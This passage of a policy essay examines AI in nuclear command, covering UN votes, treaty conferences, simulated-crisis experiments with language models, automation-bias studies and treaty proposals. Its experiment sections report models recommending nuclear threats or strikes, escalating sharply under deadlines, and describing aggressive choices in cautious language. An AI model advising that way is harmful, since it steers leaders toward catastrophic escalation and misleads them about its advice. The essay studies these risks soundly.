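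The three governments may have had other reasons that they did not give. They had already published the policies mentioned in the second paragraph, but had not explained how they put them into practice. None of them has said publicly which steps in early warning need a human, and a yes vote would have made it harder to refuse when other countries asked.

For the United States, the vote was also part of a wider policy. The Assembly adopted two related resolutions the same day, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against all three, while Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one. The resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported an earlier version in 2024, but this time, Bjertén and Varella report, it told the committee that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN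 would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". In a separate statement on nuclear weapons, *Explanation of vote* (2025), it blamed China and Russia for the lack of progress on disarmament and said there was no shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate argued that the committee should not consider AI in nuclear forces separately from the rest of the strategic balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such a sensitive discussion. The delegate also called the resolution premature, because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and any commitment could be interpreted in different ways.

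Russia is right about the definitions, but the third paragraph of the resolution calls for governments to develop common understandings, which could lead to a definition. A government also does not seem to need an agreed definition of AI before promising that no machine will launch its missiles. The Lima sentence does not use the term. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is easier to defend, since only they know how their systems work. Its leaders had an opportunity for such talks in Shenzhen a year later, but the declaration they signed did not mention AI.

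China did not explain its abstention when it spoke before the vote, but it explained why it opposed a Japanese resolution on disarmament. It objected, among other things, to attempts to set a uniform standard for openness about nuclear forces, and said each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose. That may also be why it could not support a request to publish policies on nuclear command, even in a text that quoted China's promise with approval.

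India and Pakistan did not mention the resolution in their spoken explanations either. Both refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistan told the committee that it does not consider itself bound by any conclusion of the treaty's conferences. The resolution gives part of the follow-up work to "meetings of parties to relevant treaties", which would exclude the two countries. Pakistan's separate vote for the paragraph on technical faults suggests that it did not dispute the description of the danger.

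Israel could hardly publish a policy on nuclear weapons it does not acknowledge having. North Korea's own law provides for an automatic nuclear strike, which would have been hard to reconcile with the resolution if a machine ever carried it out.

Some supporters also had reservations, because a country that demands human control over nuclear weapons might seem to accept the weapons as long as a person fires them. Zimbabwe (2025) told the committee that its vote was not a licence for any use or threat of use. The resolution's preamble addresses this concern by stating that measures to reduce nuclear risk are no substitute for disarmament.

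### The First Committee in autumn 2026

The subject returned to the committee's agenda in October 2026, as the Assembly had decided. It is not clear whether the committee voted on a new text about nuclear command. The debate on military AI was much like the previous year's. PressAfrik reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets in war. The United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss "super intelligence" in the military domain.

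Manish Tewari, a member of parliament who spoke for the Indian delegation, said that decisions about using nuclear weapons must stay firmly under human control, according to Indian Defense News' *India Urges Legally Binding Nuclear Disarmament Framework At UN* (2026). He said India was also ready to turn its promise not to use nuclear weapons first into a binding agreement among many states.

India has put forward its own resolution, "Reducing Nuclear Danger", every year since 1998. It calls for countries to take their nuclear weapons off high alert and stop aiming them at targets. Taking weapons off alert might do more to prevent a launch based on a false warning than the Mexican text would, because a false alarm can end before the weapons are ready to launch. The two resolutions would work well together, since the Mexican text deals with who gives the launch order and India's deals with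 how quickly anyone can carry it out. India nevertheless abstained on the Mexican text in 2025.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

Almost every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. Its members normally meet every five years to review how well it is working. The United States and Russia stated their current positions on human control in their national reports to the 2026 conference in New York.

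The conference ended in May without an agreed final document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022, so it produced no common promise on AI. On 27 October, the First Committee voted 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions, to approve a Japanese resolution that referred to this failure, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

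A sentence on human control in a conference's final document would have carried more weight than the same sentence in resolution 80/23. These conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China would all have had to accept it. It would still have been a political commitment without verification, but any member could have asked the five governments at the next conference what they had done about it. The General Assembly cannot press that question very hard with governments that voted against the resolution.

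Such a sentence is also much harder to obtain at a treaty conference than in the General Assembly, which could outvote Russia. The conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block it. Six months before the conference, Russia had told the First Committee that any commitment on AI in nuclear command was premature.

Even a successful conference would have left out four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India and Pakistan have the shortest missile flight times of any nuclear-armed rivals, so they perhaps have the most reason to let a machine assess a warning.

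### The ban treaty's declaration

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021, goes further than any of these texts by banning its members from having nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that AI and other new technologies could increase nuclear risks, and that nuclear-armed states should ensure human control of their weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* reports that the treaty's 75 members took part, along with 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it and 46 observers.

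The declaration improves on resolution 80/23 in one respect by explicitly mentioning early-warning systems in its warning. A government could not easily claim, then, that the warning doesn't cover software that combines satellite and radar data.

However, the countries that issued the request belong to the ban treaty and have no nuclear command systems to automate, so it concerns only governments that were not there. The United States, Britain and France had told the First Committee in 2025 that they do not support the treaty, and that it does not change their legal obligations or contribute to international law that could bind them.

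The conference achieved more on matters where its members could act themselves. They agreed on a UN-run programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but they put off creating a trust fund.

### Can texts like these restrain the states that have the weapons?

Supporters of these texts expect them to work slowly. They expect repeated declarations to establish that decent governments keep humans in control, until automating its forces becomes too politically damaging for a government that wants to do it. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the ban treaty conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its compensation law. These are gains for the people affected, but compensating people for past tests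 is much easier for a government than changing how it would fight a nuclear war.

The national pledges provide better evidence. Pakistan stated its position on human control in a reply to an earlier UN resolution on military AI, so in that case a UN text led a nuclear-armed state to put a promise in writing. India and Russia published statements on human control within six months of resolution 80/23, although neither had voted for it. The timing does not prove much, because Russia had to report to a treaty conference and India might have spoken anyway. But it fits the idea that governments like to have a position ready when most other countries are raising an issue.

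Sceptics reply that a rule about nuclear weapons cannot work without the states that have them. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, takes a middle position. It calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, but says rivalry and uneven commitments still limit it.

The law gives the sceptics some support. A rule can bind states without a treaty if they generally follow it and accept it as law. General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of that acceptance, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not establish it. Many of them had passed with large numbers of votes against and abstentions. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness. However, several of its opponents say they already follow the rule. If they kept saying so for long enough and began to call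 it a legal duty, their statements could do more to create binding law than another resolution passed by a large majority.

The history of nuclear testing offers some support to both sides. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but 187 countries have signed it, and North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. So a norm can restrain nuclear-armed states without a binding treaty. But the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China helped to create this norm by signing the treaty, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations can detect an explosion. Even so, in October 2025 President Trump ordered the resumption of testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Russia said it would test if the United States did. A norm of human control would be easier to abandon, since no monitoring station could detect software that violated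 it.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines was made without the United States, Russia or China, which makes it closer to the texts on AI. It has about 166 members and has stigmatised the weapon well beyond them. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had lived with the ban for years, began to withdraw in 2025 because they feared Russia and thought they might need the mines. This is the most worrying precedent for human control, because automatic launch would also be most tempting in a crisis.

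The sceptics therefore seem right that these texts would not restrain a frightened government at the last moment. But the texts could still influence officials much earlier, when they decide what to build. An automatic launch system takes years to design and test, and a government that had publicly promised not to have one would have to hide the project from its allies, and perhaps from its own legislature.

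Such pressure works best against giving machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which nearly every government already says it opposes. It works less well on the use of machines for warning and advice, because outsiders know too little to ask for anything precise. Only the nuclear-armed states can say whether their officers see the data from each sensor separately, or whether anyone must check a machine's forecast before it reaches the leader. Resolution 80/23's request for published policies could begin to get such details disclosed. Britain and France could answer it without changing their votes, by explaining which actions they consider "critical to informing" a decision.

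## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A government can keep its promise of human control and still start a nuclear war on a machine's advice, if the person who decides simply approves what the machine recommends. The risk of this depends on what a machine would recommend in a crisis and how readily people would accept it. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly in separate experiments. Recent tests of what machines recommend have used large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language.

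In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early test that put five models in charge of invented countries in simulated conflicts. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all of the models were prone to sudden escalation, and none backed down over the course of a simulation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that nuclear use was rare, but the escalation followed no predictable pattern.

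### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI published a much broader test. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. In 76, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate a crisis. Another 25 are about joining an arms control agreement, 25 are about acting against another country's nuclear programme, and 25 are about building nuclear weapons.

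The researchers put different real countries in the role of the state seeking advice. In some versions of the escalation scenarios, they also wrote that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. There was no correct answer. The main score was the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, with every scenario counting equally. The researchers shuffled the options each time so that a model's tendency to pick options by their position in the list would not distort the results.

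The score ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all the answers counted in the score were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. But Gemini was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent. A nuclear threat can make the opponent expect a strike, and in Schelling's model a country that thinks an attack is likely enough will attack first.

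The models often contradicted themselves when they received the same prompt again. The table shows how often this happened in the escalation scenarios.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear option some times but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
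| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

This instability matters because an official could keep asking a model until it gave the desired answer, and the leader might see only that answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five for a given crisis, someone who asks five times has about a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

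The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, although the crises were otherwise identical. These differences may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and many of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The added sentences about survival and a nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They clearly raised the score for only three models, by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM.

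A model that was cautious in a crisis was not always cautious elsewhere. Claude's advice on escalation was among the least forceful, but it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models did. Almost every answer from every model opposed building nuclear weapons.

### Payne's simulated crises

The benchmark tests one decision at a time, but in a real crisis each side reacts to the other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out whole crises as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

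On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

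Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of an all-out strike in 76 per cent. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because Payne counted every action above a certain level on the scale as tactical use. Threats of an all-out strike are above that level, so going straight to such a threat would count as tactical use even if the model had fired nothing. Still, the models clearly treated nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of winning. None of them chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear action, the other reduced its own level of force only a quarter of the time.

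Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in those. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of cases and lost every game against the other models. It crossed the threshold in every game with a deadline, and won six of eight. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Payne suspects that its training had taught it to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override that training. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

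All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

### Why the results differ so much

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also tested GPT-5.2, so that model can be compared across three very different set-ups. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory.

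| Test | The model's situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country in a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a fictional country | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of cases |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a fictional country that may soon lose | Crossed it in every game |
| Touchent | Is told to win against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

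GPT-5.2's behaviour depended mostly on what the researchers told it and on the rules of the game, so calling it either restrained or aggressive would be misleading.

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. A model that held back against an aggressive opponent would therefore lose. The instructions for one scenario came close to ordering a first strike. According to the history podcast Harvest of Mars, they said that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that failing to act pre-emptively meant certain destruction. In Schelling's terms, this makes a surprise attack so valuable that even a small fear of the opponent justifies one, so a rational human player might have struck first too. Two of the three all-out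 wars occurred in this scenario.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describe a small experiment that supports this criticism. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also make any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a list, so the researchers don't know which difference between the two studies mattered.

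If they are right, the finding is less reassuring, because a government that installed a machine adviser would probably give it a goal, such as defending an ally or keeping a province, and that goal alone might make its advice aggressive.

What the models have read may also explain their behaviour. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models reveal nothing about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict wars between human leaders, but it matters less here,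 because a leader who relied on a model would need to know how the model behaves.

Touchent found that small changes in wording could have large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with the same prompt in Japanese. With the English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to write out its analysis in English and in 37 per cent when told to write it in Japanese. In Japanese, the model often brought up moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

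All of these experiments also used invented crises with nothing real at stake, and the models may well have recognised them as exercises. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The benchmark did not let a model ask for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful warning. Jensen and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the model versions they tested. None of these models resembles any system that a government is known to use in nuclear command.

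So the experiments cannot establish how likely a language model used as a military adviser in the future would be to recommend a nuclear strike. They do show that the recommendation can depend on details that a leader reading it would probably never see, such as the stated goal, the deadline or the language of the analysis.

### Comparisons with human players

There is little evidence on whether people would have decided differently. Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to human experts, partly because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large and varied group. They cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with details of the scenario.

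*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities in four simulations, three of them about international disputes. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Both groups' choices became more severe from one round to the next. The models nevertheless explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk.

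An official who judges a machine's advice by the tone of its explanation might mistake a fairly aggressive recommendation for a cautious one. But the students were not experts, and the simulations were not about nuclear weapons.

AI can also influence officials long before a crisis, through training. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a George Mason University report, describes an Arctic crisis game in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. It concludes that AI can play an adversary convincingly enough to put human decision-makers under pressure. Officers who train against such an opponent may come to expect the real one to behave the same way. If the program escalates too readily, they could mistake a real Russian move for the start of an attack.

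### The case for machine advisers

A good adviser could make a mistaken strike less likely. In November 1979, a program could have detected within a second or two that the sensors contradicted NORAD's display, and shown the contradiction at the top of the screen. It could also suggest innocent explanations for a warning and remind the leader how rarely such alarms have been real.

When the president's conference call fails to reach key advisers, a machine that raises objections might be better than no adviser. It could help without being right every time, for example by persuading the president to wait for the radar data before deciding.

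People can also do harm by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject good automated advice. In a nuclear crisis, frightened officers could similarly refuse to believe a program that correctly labels an attack warning as false.

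*Algorithmic Stability*, an earlier CSIS analysis, is also less alarming than much of the debate. It concludes that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to change how much risk of escalation leaders see. But it warns that an attack on an enemy's computers could blind the enemy and set off an automatic retaliation system.

These are good arguments for building certain kinds of adviser, but none of the experiments with language models described here tested one. Researchers asked the models what a country should do, not whether a missile warning was genuine. Lin's point about known correct answers applies here. Engineers can use past alarms to test a program that points out contradictory sensor data, but they have no such answers for testing one that recommends how far to escalate, the question on which the models were least consistent.

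### How people treat a machine's advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in a security setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail.

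After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft, each for no more than ten seconds. In most rounds, a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI, then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it to participants as thoroughly tested or still in training.

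People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more have learned its limits. Participants also switched more when the task was harder, and less when they had done well during practice.

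The adviser was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. These figures therefore measure how much people relied on AI, and only indirectly how often it misled them.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched from their first answer to an AI's wrong one. They used only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could have seen the right answer. Civilians made this mistake in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets made it less often. Hearing that the adviser had been thoroughly tested made cadets nearly twice as likely to change their answer, but made almost no difference to civilians.

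Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the result, but they cannot prove it. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the cadets had better reason to trust their own first answers. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, while the civilians got only 52 per cent, little better than guessing. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys.

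A president deciding whether to launch would be in a very different position from the participants in these experiments, who risked nothing and could check the aircraft against a guide. A president cannot personally check a missile warning and has probably never practised the decision often enough to become confident in it. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that being unable to check and lacking confidence would both make a person rely more on the adviser. But people may become more cautious about machine advice when the stakes are very high, and a president can also ask human advisers.

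### When approval becomes a formality

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from how people use and over-rely on it. A person who must approve every recommendation could gradually come to approve them all without checking. If the machine is right for months, officers who check its work find nothing wrong, and checking may start to look like a waste of time. In it, Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more over-reliance errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

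Automation bias can affect trained soldiers too. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) likewise warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

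Machine advice is already speeding up conventional war. The American command running the war against Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The time saved could give commanders longer to think, but they may also use it to attack more targets.

There are reasons to doubt that approval is bound to become a formality. The West Point results suggest that the right people, with the right training, can resist bad advice. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. The organisation using the machine also matters. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that suggested targets in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect,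 and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' rules were more to blame than inattentive officers.

These replies show that meaningful approval is possible, but not that a promise of human control is enough to produce it. Officers need years to train and gain experience, while a software update may give them a new system. Experience also prepares them poorly for nuclear decisions, because they may never see a real attack and rarely see a convincing false alarm.

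Armed forces could test their approval procedures with the method used in the aircraft experiments. During exercises, they could give officers a set of recommendations, a known share of them wrong, and record how many of the wrong ones they rejected. They would also have to include correct recommendations that seem surprising, because rejecting everything is no safer than accepting everything. If officers approved nearly all the wrong recommendations, the government would know that human approval added very little protection.

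### What an agreement would have to cover

A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not cover the advice AI gives leaders, so an agreement would have to address that too. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a system that advises commanders can influence decisions to kill without carrying them out, and so escape rules written for autonomous weapons. They propose stricter oversight of AI that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. In nuclear command, that would include a program that ranks responses for the president. The same rule should cover forecasts of an enemy attack, like those the KGB's computer model produced. For warning systems, the agreement would need to guarantee that leaders receive the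 separate sensor readings as well as the AI's conclusion.

A testing requirement would have to cover the complete system that officers use, including its instructions and data, because the same model can behave very differently under other instructions. Testers would need to repeat each question many times and vary the goal, the deadline, the country and the language. Officers should take part in the tests, because poor advice does less harm if they usually reject it. A government could run these tests without showing its rivals the results.

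The hardest part may be ensuring that leaders have time to disagree with a machine's advice. A short deadline made GPT-5.2 more aggressive in Payne's games, and it also leaves people less able to check what a machine tells them. The advice may therefore be worst when leaders are least able to question it. Horowitz expects governments confident they could retaliate after an attack to be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Such a government can tell its officers, and any machine that advises them, that they do not have to decide before the missiles are due to land.

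## Current proposals for a binding agreement

Researchers, campaigners and a few politicians want governments to turn their pledges of human control into a binding agreement. In September 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, urged UN members to sign a legally binding agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control (WORLD, *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, 2025). In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems.

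The laureates did not define "reckless", so their treaty might still allow a good deal of AI. In a speech to the same meeting, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said more specifically that he wanted AI warning systems physically separated from launch authority and no AI selection of nuclear targets. In September he added, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that the commitment to human control should ideally be a binding agreement, with independent audits and regular reports by military officials.

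Russian and Chinese experts took part in some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with an Indian think tank, followed three years of meetings between experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) grew out of an unofficial dialogue between American and Russian specialists, who did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. Su and colleagues, in an October 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), consider blanket bans on military AI unlikely but suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an early goal.

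These proposals contain six main obligations.

| Obligation | Danger it addresses | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine may launch nuclear weapons by itself | A machine with launch authority | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, Kimball, Su and colleagues |
| AI warning systems have no link to launch controls and a second source to check them | A false report of an attack | Future of Life Institute, Kimball |
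| Limits on AI that selects targets or forecasts attacks | Bad advice | Kimball, Future of Life Institute |
| Shared testing standards | False reports and bad advice | Future of Life Institute, Su and colleagues |
| Notice of serious malfunctions | One side mistakes the other's error for preparations to attack | Future of Life Institute, NTI |
| No attacks on nuclear command and warning systems | A non-nuclear attack provokes a nuclear launch | NTI, Future of Life Institute |

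### Keeping machines away from the launch order

A ban on giving machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons is the simplest of the six. Su and colleagues think it might have to cover weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Otherwise a government could build an autonomous missile, call it conventional and fit a nuclear warhead later. No autonomous nuclear weapon is thought to be in service, so a ban now would not require any government to dismantle one. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He could change his mind as the technology improves, which is a reason to agree on a ban early.

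AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would never let a machine make the decision to launch, because an elected leader who proposed it would soon be out of office and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. This is probably right in ordinary times. But a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war loses no power by delegating to a machine that will carry out his orders after his death. That was the appeal of the automatic trigger that Soviet engineers designed. A senior party official approved it, but the chief of the general staff then rejected it.

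### Rules for warning and advice

The Future of Life Institute proposes an "air gap" between the computers that warn or advise and those that transmit a launch order. The two would have no electronic connection, so a person would have to carry any information between them. A software fault or a hacker in the warning system could then cause a false alarm but not a launch. The institute also wants a second source of information wherever a government uses probabilistic AI to detect threats.

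Commanders may object that both rules waste time that AI could save. ORF points out that AI could also reduce false alarms by processing warning data more accurately. The armed forces are already incorporating AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which would make an air gap harder to maintain.

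Neither rule forbids AI in early warning. A program can process sensor data at any speed, provided officers also receive readings that have not passed through it. Those separate readings are worth some delay, because a single AI that processes data from both sensors can make both appear to report an attack. They matter more than the air gap in early warning, because a person can relay a false warning across the gap.

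Kimball would ban AI from selecting targets for war plans and from "adaptive targeting", the choice of new targets once a war has begun. Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026) proposes minimum conditions for any AI that leaders consult. Leaders would have to know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

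Deciding which software counts as advice is difficult. Gryazin notes that AI is already part of intelligence analysis and military planning, and officials who brief a leader will use it to prepare. A ban on all of it would be unworkable. His conditions avoid this problem because they apply to the briefing, not the software. For example, an officer might have to say that an estimate came from a model and that no sensor had confirmed it.

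The Future of Life Institute wants governments to avoid systems that might "autonomously initiate pre-emptive strikes based on predictive algorithms". That wording would still allow an advisory program like the KGB's computer model. An agreement therefore needs a separate rule that stops governments from treating a forecast as sufficient grounds for a strike, whether a person or a machine gives the order.

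### Testing standards and notices of malfunction

Governments could agree on how to test AI for nuclear command without showing each other their software. The Future of Life Institute wants international testing protocols and agreed levels of performance. Each country might test its program on old false alarms and contradictory sensor data, and count how often the program wrongly reports an attack. Countries could publish the method but keep the exact scenarios secret, so that an enemy could not learn how to fool the program.

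It is much harder to prove by testing that a program is safe. If the standard allowed one false report in 10,000 trials, a program with exactly that error rate would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a mistake. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error. There have been far fewer missile alarms than that, so nearly all the trials would be simulations, and the program might behave differently in a real crisis. A shared standard could still eliminate bad programs and restrict the good ones to uses where an independent source can catch their mistakes.

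The institute's proposed channel for malfunctions would let the five countries contact each other quickly if AI in nuclear command failed or there was any doubt. Su and colleagues think hotlines for AI-related operations could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. One reason to expect such arrangements to last is the 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches, which Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) presents as a model of how technical measures can survive extreme political tension.

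A government may refuse to report a fault in its warning system because an enemy could learn of the weakness. But it could begin by explaining only what the enemy can already see. In June 1980, the United States could have told the Soviet Union that a computer error had caused bomber crews to start their engines and that the crews were standing down. It could have explained the faulty chip after replacing it.

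Communicating quickly enough is the harder problem. The specialists in the NTI dialogue wanted Washington and Moscow to use their existing cyber hotline within hours of an incident, but the main alarm of June 1980 lasted only 33 minutes. They warned that the links between the two countries' risk reduction centres might not survive a nuclear crisis. They suggested new secure links between the leaders and a virtual centre, which China could join, for sharing launch data. This might avoid some of the disputes over taxes and liability that stopped the joint centre in Moscow.

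### Why an attack on warning or command systems is so dangerous

An enemy planning a nuclear strike would have good reason to blind the other side's satellites and cut its communications first. When a warning satellite stops working in a crisis, the government that relies on it has to consider that missiles may follow. It also has less time to find out, because it may no longer be able to order retaliation if more links fail. This pressure to launch exists even if the attacker only wanted to disrupt conventional forces or steal information.

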